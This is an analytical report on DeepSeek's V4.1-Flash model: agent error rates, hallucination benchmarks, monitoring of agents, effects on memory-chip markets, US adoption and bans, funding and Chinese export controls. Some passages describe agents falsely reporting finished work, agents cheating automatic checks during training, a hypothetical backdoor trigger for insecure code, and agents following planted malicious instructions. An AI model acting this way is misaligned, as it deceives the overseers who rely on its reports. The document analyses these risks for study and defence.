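0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077

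If checks catch and repair 80% of the errors, the chance of an unrepaired error falls from 5% to 1% per step, and the chance that all 50 steps end up right rises to about 60%. The last column below assumes that checks repair 98% of errors.

| Steps | No repairs | 80% of errors repaired | 98% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.9% | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 60.5% | 95.1% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 13.4% | 81.9% |

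Real steps aren't independent. Errors tend to cluster in tasks that are hard for the model, so more tasks finish without an error than the formula predicts. If half of the tasks have a success rate of 99% per step and the other half 91%, the average is still 95%, but about 31% of 50-step tasks contain no error, instead of 8%.

Dependence can also make things worse, because an agent that misreads a configuration file in step 3 may rely on the same mistake in steps 10 and 20. This doesn't affect the 8% figure, since a single error spoils the run. But it makes the 60% figure too optimistic, because an agent that checks its work against a false belief will see no inconsistency. The same problem arises if a second copy of the same model does the checking.

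Some errors don't matter because the agent can detect and fix them. If an agent tries to open a file that doesn't exist, the computer returns an error message and the agent looks for the right one. Coding agents get such feedback constantly, which helps explain how V4.1-Flash-1017 can solve 77% of the tasks on DeepSWE. If those tasks took 50 steps each, the model would need to get about 99.5% of steps right, counting the errors it repairs as successes. A research agent gets no error message when it writes a false date into a report.

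Artificial Analysis argues that an analyst agent is useful only if people don't have to recheck its answers. In one of its agent tests, AA-AnalystAgent, the model therefore answers each of 80 questions about spreadsheets and documents five times, and a question counts only if all five answers are correct. A model that is right 90% of the time would score 59% if all the questions were equally hard.

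### False facts, invented results and false reports

"Hallucination" covers several different failures in agent work:

| Failure | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | The agent misremembers the notice period in an employment law | Compare with a reliable source |
| Invented file or tool result | It quotes a clause that isn't in the contract | Compare with the files and the record of tool calls |
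| False report of finished work | It reports that all tests passed when two failed | Run the tests again |

AA-Omniscience covers only false facts. The most relevant test for invented content is the *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, which Artificial Analysis built with the legal AI company Harvey. In each of its 120 tasks, an agent without internet access reads the documents in a case and writes, for example, a memo or a summary of a deposition.

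One AI judge then lists statements that contradict the documents, cite passages that don't exist or make specific claims about the case without basis. A second, more sceptical judge re-examines each item and can dismiss it. A hallucination is "material" if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point, and a single material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero. The judges don't check references to statutes or earlier court decisions, so the test misses one well-known kind of legal hallucination.

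Among the 15 highest-ranked results, material hallucinations range from 0.03 per task for several OpenAI models to 1.68 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Muse Spark's work was also the most complete of the group, meeting 96% of the grading criteria. V4.1-Flash isn't among these 15, so the test doesn't show how it compares with the leading proprietary models.

False reports of finished work are the hardest to detect from published scores. Most coding benchmarks use a program to check the final state of the files, so an agent that fails and admits it gets the same zero as one that fails and claims success. In several of Artificial Analysis's tests, agents can abandon a task and give a reason, but in the legal test an abandoned task also scores zero, so bluffing scores no worse than admitting failure, as on ordinary quizzes.

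Training can create the same incentive. An agent that has learned to cheat on automatic checks, as some did during DeepSeek's training, might also falsely report success. DeepSeek hasn't published a rate for false reports.

### Whether a quiz score predicts agent failures

AA-Omniscience seems to be a poor guide to how well a model completes agent tasks. Grok 4.5 beat V4.1-Flash by 30 points on AA-Omniscience, but V4.1-Flash did better on all four agent tests in the same comparison, including office automation (69% to 58%) and command-line tasks (27% to 11%).

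DeepSeek's own models show a similar pattern. Between April and July, V4-Flash improved so much on GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, that the July version would be expected to win about 89% of direct comparisons with the April one. Its accuracy on AA-Omniscience didn't change, and it still gave wrong answers to 84% of the questions it didn't get right.

These comparisons measure finished tasks, not hallucinations, so a report can win one and still contain an invented figure that the judge overlooked. The legal test is more relevant, but it also gives little support for a strong connection. GPT-6 Astra had only 0.03 material hallucinations per task in that test, yet it isn't in the top three on AA-Omniscience for accuracy, hallucination rate or net score.

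Jackson and colleagues warn that their reliability categories may not hold in other situations. A low AA-Omniscience score is still a good reason not to let an agent rely on its memory for obscure facts, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the agent will invent a test result.

### Search and page reading

In October, DeepSeek opened its search engine and a tool called Fetch to outside developers. Fetch retrieves the text of a web page and costs the same per call as a search, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Rolls Out Faster, Cheaper AI Model, Opens Search Tools to Developers* (2026). An agent checking ten facts, with one search and one page for each, would incur $0.015 in fees. Reading ten pages of 5,000 tokens each would add $0.0075 at off-peak prices.

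DeepSeek says the search engine favours authoritative and up-to-date sources and filters out spam written to rank highly in search engines, text planted to influence the answers of AI models, and poor machine-written pages. This matters because a false statement copied from a bad page is no more useful than an invented one. But DeepSeek gives no figures for how often the filter works or how much the tools reduce hallucination.

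The closest measurement is the September version's 27-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam when it used tools. That result doesn't show how often the model declined to answer or how well the new search product works.

A search engine helps only if the model uses it, and a model that is rarely uncertain about what it recalls may not search. Suppose the model from the earlier example, with 40 right answers, 45 wrong and 15 declined, finds the correct answer in 80% of its searches. If it searches only when it would otherwise have declined, it gets 12 more questions right but still gives 45 wrong answers. If the developer makes it search every time, it gets 80 right and at most 20 wrong.

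Jackson and colleagues likewise say that models that misjudge their own knowledge may call tools when they don't need them and ignore them when they do. They add that searching well takes some knowledge. A model that doesn't recognise an abbreviation, for example, may search for the wrong thing. They suggest that models with little knowledge but good judgement about its limits may be particularly suitable for work with tools. V4.1-Flash seems to have a lot of knowledge but poor judgement about its limits, so developers would do well to require a source for important claims rather than let the model decide whether it needs one.

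Web search can't help with the other failures, because no web page lists the files in a company's private folder or records whether an agent ran its tests.

### The outside monitor

Those failures need a check on the agent itself. On 31 October, the DeepSeek Harness team published an article about agents that run continuously, which it calls "super-agents". They monitor a user's messages, calendar, email and work systems and act on what they find. According to a China Securities Journal summary on Eastmoney, DeepSeek thinks existing agents can't do this for many tasks at once because a person has to keep track of them all.

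DeepSeek's design has two layers and responds to events, such as a new message, so nobody has to start each task. It also includes an external "watchdog", which in computing usually means a separate program that detects when another program has crashed or stopped responding, and often restarts it. If DeepSeek's watchdog does only this, it will catch an agent that gets stuck but not one that reports a false result.

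An outside monitor could do more, because the harness carries out every tool call and can keep a record that doesn't depend on the agent's memory. If the agent reports that 42 tests passed, the monitor can check whether they ran and what the result was. It can also check that any file the agent cites exists. These checks need no language model and should catch many invented tool results and false reports. They can't show whether the tests were the right ones or whether a fact from the agent's memory is true.

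DeepSeek already uses a super-agent internally to reproduce and fix bugs, respond to code reviews and help develop DeepSeek Harness. When an employee mentions a problem in a group chat, the agent can start investigating without being asked. Reproducing a bug before fixing it is a sensible safeguard, because an agent is unlikely to reproduce a bug it hallucinated.

The summary contains no measurements of any of this. Judging the watchdog requires knowing what share of errors it catches and how often it raises a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged even 2% of correct steps, a 50-step task would produce about one false alarm, and people might start to ignore the alarms.

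DeepSeek also wants people to concentrate on higher-level decisions and on accepting finished work. That saves time, but fewer people then see the intermediate steps, and an agent that runs all day takes far more than 50 of them. If each step has a 99.9% chance of leaving no unrepaired error, a run of 1,000 independent steps has only a 37% chance of containing none. Automatic checks therefore have to be better when people look at fewer of the steps.

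### The smaller cache and the active parameters

The available scores don't show that V4.1-Flash's smaller cache or low number of active parameters causes it to hallucinate, although Ferreira's headline suggests a trade-off between low running costs and hallucination.

The V4 previews are the best evidence on how model size affects hallucination. V4-Pro has nearly four times as many active parameters as V4-Flash and more than five times as many in total. Its accuracy was about six points higher, but its hallucination rate was almost the same, at 94% compared with 96% for V4-Flash. By July, new post-training alone had cut V4-Flash's rate to 84%, so training can affect how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer.

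V4.1-Flash has a much smaller cache than V4-Flash, but its net score is higher, at −5 compared with −16. If the smaller cache caused more hallucination, we would expect a lower score. But the new model also differs in size and training data, which could hide some harm from the smaller cache.

AA-Omniscience is also the wrong test for this question because it measures factual knowledge, which is stored in the model's weights, while the cache holds the text of the current task. A compressed cache would be more likely to make an agent misquote a long contract than get the heating value of coke wrong. On AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, V4.1-Flash scored 84% and Grok 4.5 79%. This is some evidence against serious damage at those lengths, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the cache.

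## Reaction of investors, businesses and governments

Investors reacted to V4.1-Flash in September mainly because of its smaller cache. If a model's cache takes up only a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory, the companies that run it might buy fewer memory chips. The October update did not change the cache, and the clearest response to the update came from developers.

### Memory shares in September

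On 11 September 2026, the day after DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, shares in Samsung Electronics fell 3.5% and those in SK Hynix fell 2.2%. The two South Korean companies make most of the world's HBM. Taipei Times' *DeepSeek tests South Korean memory makers’ stocks with demand doubts* (2026), a Bloomberg story, links the fall to DeepSeek's statement about HBM and to fears of higher US interest rates. 葉 (2026), in *AI模型稱節省記憶體 三星、SK海力士股價應聲下跌*, adds weak US technology shares, rising bond yields and a higher oil price. With so many possible causes, it's impossible to say how much of the fall was due to DeepSeek.

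The fall was also ordinary for these shares, which still often moved by 5% or more in a day. On 28 July they had dropped by as much as 9.5%, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix slide amid Nvidia financing worries, China competition* (2026). Investors were then worried about a possible $250 billion Nvidia financing for an OpenAI project and about Chinese progress in semiconductors. They also already doubted future demand for memory, partly because of cheap AI models.

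Shares in the Taiwanese memory makers Nanya and Winbond also weakened in September, according to 三立新聞網's *DeepSeek籌備上市！估值上看11兆 新模型嚇壞記憶體股*. Neither company is a major producer of HBM, so investors seem to have been selling memory shares in general.

Most investors saw the news as a short-term setback, Taipei Times reported. Ha SeokKeun of Eugene Asset Management expected DeepSeek's model to feed worries about chip demand for a while, but thought new models from Meta and OpenAI would matter more because they increase the actual use of AI. Isaac Thong, who manages an Asian fund at Aberdeen, preferred the Korean memory makers to any other semiconductor shares because they looked cheap. They traded at about four times expected annual earnings, compared with 19 times for an index of global chipmakers. A price that low usually means many investors doubt the profits will last, so DeepSeek's news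 reached people who were already nervous. Korean retail investors had sold about $10 billion of the two stocks in September before the month was half over.

### The October update and the November fall

DeepSeek released the October update on a Saturday, when the stock exchanges in Seoul and New York were closed. A share-price reaction is hard to identify on the following Monday, 19 October. The update did not change the model's cache or prices, so it gave investors in memory makers no new reason to sell. The US government also published a ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies that Monday, which would make any share-price movement hard to interpret.

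AI shares did fall sharply a few weeks later. The Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5% on 5 November, according to The Next Web. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. Samsung and SK Hynix plunged again on 20 November. *Samsung, SK hynix tumble as analysts split on chip outlook* (Choi, 2026) attributes this to a sell-off of technology shares on Wall Street and growing fear of an AI bubble. None of these explanations involves DeepSeek. Cheap Chinese models may have added to the doubts about returns on AI spending, but the timing alone is not evidence that the October update did.

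Usage figures show a more plausible response. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers send requests to many companies' models. From 2 to 8 November, V4.1-Flash processed 53 trillion tokens there, a quarter of the total, and ranked first for the third week in a row, according to 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026). The streak therefore began in the week of 19 October, right after the update.

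The low price, as well as the better weights, may have attracted developers. Wright reported on 20 October that OpenRouter offered V4.1-Flash at $0.035 per million input tokens and $0.12 per million output tokens, far below DeepSeek's off-peak prices for new input and for output. OpenRouter also accounts for only a small part of the model's total use. Its 53 trillion tokens a week are about a twentieth of the volume DeepSeek reported for just one of its own clusters, 155 trillion a day.

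### Whether a smaller cache reduces demand for memory

Suppose that a company keeps 1,000 conversations in memory at once and their caches take up 100 GB of HBM. If each cache shrinks to a quarter of its size, the same conversations take up 25 GB. With 2,000 conversations the company needs 50 GB, with 4,000 it needs 100 GB again, and with 6,000 it needs 150 GB. In general,

new cache memory = old cache memory × growth in use ÷ 4

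so a fourfold saving reduces demand only if use grows less than fourfold. "Use" here means the number of tokens in memory at one time, which also grows when conversations get longer. Twice as many conversations, each twice as long, would cancel the saving.

For a server's memory as a whole, it takes less growth to cancel the saving. As 葉 notes, DeepSeek's claim covers only the KV cache, and chips also have to hold the model's weights. If the cache takes up a share *s* of the memory, then

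new total memory = old total memory × growth in use × (1 − *s* + *s*/4)

If *s* is one half, the saving is 37.5%, and a 1.6-fold increase in use cancels it. This assumes that operators add copies of the weights in proportion to use and that the weights stay the same size. V4.1-Flash's weights are larger than V4-Flash's, so a smaller increase would cancel the saving.

Use has recently grown much faster than that. Menlo Ventures, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, estimates that monthly token use on open models grew 22.5-fold between September 2025 and September 2026, to about 2,900 trillion. The figure for closed models grew 12.1-fold, according to 凤凰网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), which summarises Menlo's report. The table shows how long use would take to cancel the saving at various steady growth rates if every model adopted a cache like DeepSeek's on the same day.

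| Growth in use per year | If cache is all of the memory | If cache is half of the memory |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5-fold (open models, past year) | 5.3 months | 1.8 months |
| 12.1-fold (closed models, past year) | 6.7 months | 2.3 months |
| 4-fold | 12 months | 4.1 months |
| 2-fold | 24 months | 8.1 months |

If use kept growing at last year's rate, the saving would delay the growth in demand by a few months at most. But growth that fast can't continue for long, and if use only doubled each year, the saving would noticeably affect memory makers. Other developers would also need time to adopt the design, because DeepSeek built the shared cache into the model's architecture and trained the model with it from the start.

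According to 葉, some analysts go further and argue that lower costs will increase the demand for memory by leading more companies to build AI into their products. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. This is a stronger claim than saying that demand will keep growing, because most of last year's growth might have happened without any saving, as models improved and companies began to use agents. For a smaller cache to increase the demand for memory, the lower cost itself would have to raise use to four times its previous level, or 1.6 times if cache is half of the memory.

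DeepSeek's price cuts don't seem large enough for the fourfold case. The coding task in the earlier example would have cost $0.063 at V4-Flash's off-peak prices in early September, and it costs $0.043 with V4.1-Flash, or 32% less. For that cut alone to quadruple use, each 10% price cut would have to raise use by about 46%. The 1.6-fold case is more realistic, since each 10% cut would have to raise use by only about 14%.

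If use keeps growing at anything like its recent rate, memory makers will therefore probably sell more for AI in 2027 than in 2026, but perhaps less than they would have sold without the saving. An investor who had paid a share price that assumed the faster growth could reasonably sell on the news.

### The memory shortage

In 2026, demand for memory exceeded supply. 葉 reports that the research company TrendForce forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM, the working memory in computers and servers, would rise by 90% to 95% in the first quarter and by another 58% to 63% in the second. Together, those increases would triple the price in half a year. TrendForce also expected the price of NAND flash, which is used in SSDs, to rise by 70% to 75% in the second quarter.

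Reducing memory use has less effect on memory sales during a shortage. In a hypothetical case where customers want 130 units and manufacturers can make only 100, demand could fall by a fifth, to 104, and manufacturers would still sell everything they made. But they may have to charge less, and Samsung and SK Hynix owe their recent profits largely to high prices, so their shares could fall even while they sell all they can make.

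The memory shortage had not ended by December. The market research company IDC says supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity, and it expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026 (cited in Android Authority, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*). If V4.1-Flash has reduced demand for memory, the effect is too small to see in these figures.

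V4.1-Flash also moves some demand from HBM to conventional DRAM, because operators can keep its Engram tables in a server's main memory. Samsung and SK Hynix sell both types of memory.

### American companies that switched

US companies had begun to adopt cheap Chinese models well before V4.1-Flash. In June, DeepSeek topped a spending tracker's list of "trending" suppliers to American companies, according to *More US firms turn to China’s DeepSeek over pricey Silicon Valley AI* (Shen, 2026).

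Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with 25 employees, switched its default model from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek's V4 that month. 凤凰网 reports that Lindy's monthly API bill had been higher than its payroll. Lindy says the switch cut the cost of running models by about 95%, saving millions of dollars a year, and that V4 succeeds as often as Claude but is slightly slower.

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made a similar change with models from DeepSeek's Chinese competitors. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7 had become the default for all its engineers. Coinbase now uses them for routine work such as code review and document summaries, which it previously gave to the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. Its AI spending fell by nearly half even though its token use kept growing rapidly. Coinbase did not lower its engineers' usage limits, which it said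 91% of them had never reached.

Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and neither includes a detailed comparison of quality. Both companies also had unusually good reasons to switch. A start-up that spends more on API fees than on payroll will accept a slower model more readily than a company that spends 1% of its budget on AI.

Other companies have limited their spending without changing supplier. Wright says the consulting company Accenture recently told many employees to spend no more than $29 a month on Claude. Earlier in the year, it had reportedly told senior staff that their promotion depended on using AI. Such caps could help DeepSeek too, because employees can do more work on a fixed budget with a cheaper model. Wright lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which are 67 and 83 times DeepSeek's off-peak prices, respectively.

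American developers have also responded with open models. Nvidia-backed Reflection AI presented one in early October as an alternative to Chinese models, according to Peng (2026) in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*. Meta and Nvidia also offer open-weight models.

### Nine-tenths of a small market

In November, many Chinese outlets reported that 89% of US companies' spending on open models goes to Chinese ones. They quoted the figure correctly from Menlo's *2026 State of Enterprise AI* report, but it is easy to misunderstand.

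The polling company Morning Consult questioned 400 decision-makers at US companies for Menlo between 8 and 26 September. Together they were responsible for more than $4 billion of AI spending. Among open models, the shares of spending were:

| Model | Developer | Share of spending on open models |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi | Moonshot (China) | 61% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek (China) | 15% |
| GLM | Zhipu (China) | 11% |
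| Llama | Meta (US) | 7% |
| Qwen | Alibaba (China) | 3% |

Open models account for only 4% of US companies' spending on models. Chinese open models make up 89% of that, or about $3.60 of every $100 spent on models, and DeepSeek's make up about 60 cents. Over the same period, the share of AI spending that went to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rose from 50% to 69%.

The 4% looks low beside Menlo's other finding that open models process 19% of the tokens, but the two figures agree. Open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed models about $0.70, so the open models' share of spending should be

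(19 × 0.13) / (19 × 0.13 + 81 × 0.70) = 2.47 / 59.17 = 4.2%

Companies that switch to a cheap model account for very little of total spending, even if they use it heavily. Open models' share of tokens is therefore a better measure of how much companies use them, while their share of spending shows how much revenue American labs have lost so far.

Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026) points out, so it has an interest in how the market is portrayed, although it isn't obvious which way this would bias the 89% figure. A more practical weakness is that a few heavy users can account for much of a model's share of spending. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and one or two customers of that size could account for much of Kimi's 61%.

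Some reports also changed what the figure covers. 凤凰网's *Menlo Ventures报告：中国AI模型占全球开源模型企业支出89%，Kimi、DeepSeek、GLM位列前三* (2026) describes it as a share of global spending, but Morning Consult asked only people at American companies. Not all of the money reaches China, because customers often pay an American host such as Fireworks to run a Chinese model, and under an open licence like DeepSeek's the host can keep the entire fee.

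The figure also shows little about V4.1-Flash, because the survey began two days before the model's release. Any effect of the October update would appear only in later data. By the week of 2 to 8 November, Chinese models accounted for 55% of tokens on OpenRouter and had been ahead of American ones for 28 weeks. Menlo's much lower figures are compatible with this, because OpenRouter's customers are spread around the world and chose a service that makes it easy to compare prices and switch models.

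### DeepSeek's second funding round

DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan in its first outside funding round earlier in 2026, at a valuation of $52 billion to $59 billion. Liang Wenfeng contributed about 20 billion yuan. The gaming and messaging company Tencent contributed about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026).

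DeepSeek initially sought another 50 billion yuan in its second funding round. Investor demand rose after it released V4.1-Flash, and by 6 October Bloomberg reported that the round would reach at least 80 billion. On 30 October, DoNews, citing The Information, reported a total of 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors. Tencent and CATL again led the round. Tencent invested another 10 billion yuan, and CATL and its chairman together invested the same amount.

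According to The Information, DeepSeek had doubled its target because Nvidia's best chips were getting more expensive and because it wanted a reserve in case the AI boom turned out to be a bubble. Wanting a reserve soon looked prudent, since AI shares fell sharply the following week.

DeepSeek has not announced the amount, but company registration records published in November fit the reports. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, a partnership set up for the second-round investors now holds 17.3% of DeepSeek. Tencent's affiliates contributed about 9.6% of the partnership's money. If that was 10 billion yuan, the whole round was

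10 billion ÷ 0.096 ≈ 104 billion yuan

which is very close to the reported 105.5 billion. Yicai Global puts DeepSeek's value after the round at about 615.5 billion yuan, or $91.7 billion. This isn't independent evidence of the amount raised, because a valuation after a funding round includes the new money.

State-owned investors, including China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life, provided about 27% of the second round, up from 2% of the first. The memory maker CXMT and the chip manufacturer SMIC also invested, so DeepSeek now has part-owners that would benefit from a Chinese supply of AI chips. American critics of Chinese AI are likely to cite the larger state share, although the filing doesn't show how much influence the state-owned investors have over DeepSeek's decisions.

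DeepSeek has also hired CITIC Securities to prepare a possible listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, an exchange for technology companies. 三立新聞網 mentions a hoped-for market value of 2.5 trillion yuan, about four times the November valuation. DeepSeek has not settled the date, size or price of a listing.

### The US ban in federal agencies

On 19 October, two days after the update, the Department of Homeland Security published an order that bans DeepSeek from the computer systems of federal civilian agencies. According to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*, the department had issued the order in late July, before V4.1-Flash existed, so it does not appear to have been a response to the new model, despite the timing.

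Agencies must remove DeepSeek's products and may not buy new ones. The order also covers other companies' products that contain DeepSeek's technology. An American supplier that builds a document search tool on V4.1-Flash therefore can't sell it to these agencies, even if the supplier runs the weights on its own servers in Virginia. Agencies could ask for an exception in writing within 60 days of the order. Private companies may still use DeepSeek for their other customers.

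The department's reasons include DeepSeek's servers in China, the risk that Chinese authorities could obtain sensitive American information, and critical security flaws researchers found in DeepSeek's iPhone app. It also warned of malware and wrote that the models themselves "present multiple threat vectors". Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and politicising trade and technology.

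Earlier bans were narrower. U.S. federal and state authorities began restricting DeepSeek within weeks of its rise to fame in January 2025. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) compares their data concerns with those that led to the rules against equipment from the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei.

### The plan to make companies disclose Chinese models

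The US government has considered restricting private companies' use of Chinese models but has so far not done so. Cooper (2026) reported on the idea in July in *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI*. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese AI companies if it found that they had stolen intellectual property through distillation, which means training a model on another model's output.

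In November, Reuters reported a milder plan that would require US companies to disclose on their websites their use of Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House's science and technology office had discussed it. Officials hope to discourage companies from using the models without angering industry or Beijing, according to the Reuters story republished by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). It is unclear whether the plan has much support in the administration or would become a formal rule.

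Disclosure could help customers who want to know how a company handles their data, but its usefulness would depend largely on the wording. "We use a Chinese model" could mean that a company sends customers' messages to a server in China, or that it runs a retrained copy in its own data centre. The risks are very different, and a rule requiring the same statement in both cases would discourage the safer arrangement as much as the riskier one.

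In Congress, two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, began an investigation this year and wrote to Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash about the Chinese models they use. Moolenaar welcomed the disclosure plan. Reuters reported in September that a federal website also used a Chinese model, made by Alibaba, to help people search proposed regulations.

### Objections to Chinese models, and the replies

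American critics raise several objections, and running the weights on American servers answers only some of them.

| Objection | If DeepSeek runs the model | If a US company runs the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese authorities could obtain users' data | Applies | Mostly answered, if the servers can't send data out |
| DeepSeek's app has security flaws | Applies to people who use the app | Doesn't apply |
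| The model could contain hidden harmful behaviour | Applies | Applies |
| The model could censor or slant its answers | Applies | Applies, unless retraining removes the bias |
| US companies could become dependent on Chinese AI | Applies | Partly applies |

Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent, but told Reuters that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that approved American providers run the few Chinese models it uses, keeping data separate and protected. Thomson Reuters, which owns the Reuters news agency, also uses Qwen. A spokesperson said the company had "substantially retrained" the model to meet its standards for safety, accuracy and neutrality, and ran it entirely on its own infrastructure.

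Moolenaar argues that risks remain even then, and his concern about hidden behaviour is reasonable. A developer could train a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in a request. Nobody can find such a trigger by reading the model's billions of parameters, and ordinary tests would miss it unless they happened to include the phrase. There is no public evidence that V4.1-Flash contains anything like this. A company can limit the damage by restricting an agent's access to files and networks and by reviewing the code it writes, as it should with any model.

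Censorship is better documented, at least for older models. Chinese regulations require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's chatbot became known in early 2025 for refusing to discuss the 1989 massacre around Tiananmen Square. In September 2025, the US government's CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their input. Those results are for R1 and V3.1 and don't show whether V4.1-Flash has the same problems.

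Developers can retrain open-weight models to reduce censorship. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. But few companies have the skills to do this. In Menlo's survey, only 10% of AI developers did any further training of models, and 91% of those relied on outside partners. Most companies that download V4.1-Flash therefore probably use it with whatever bias it has. That bias matters a lot in a news summary or a school history tool, though it may hardly matter in a programming agent.

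Customers can keep the weights they have downloaded, so the risk of depending on DeepSeek mostly concerns future models. If DeepSeek stopped publishing new weights, or the Chinese government prevented it from doing so, the customers' models would gradually fall behind.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October, the day before the update, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreign users' access to them through websites, apps or APIs. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

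The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, which should include the September weights of V4.1-Flash and the report on its architecture. The October weights are now public too, since DeepSeek published them a day after the draft appeared. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing procedure. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

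For a future model such as V4.1-Pro, even a simplified licence could delay the release of the weights or let officials refuse it. DeepSeek could still offer the model through its API immediately. Foreign customers might then have to choose between waiting for weights they can run themselves and sending their data to DeepSeek's servers, the arrangement that worries American officials most.
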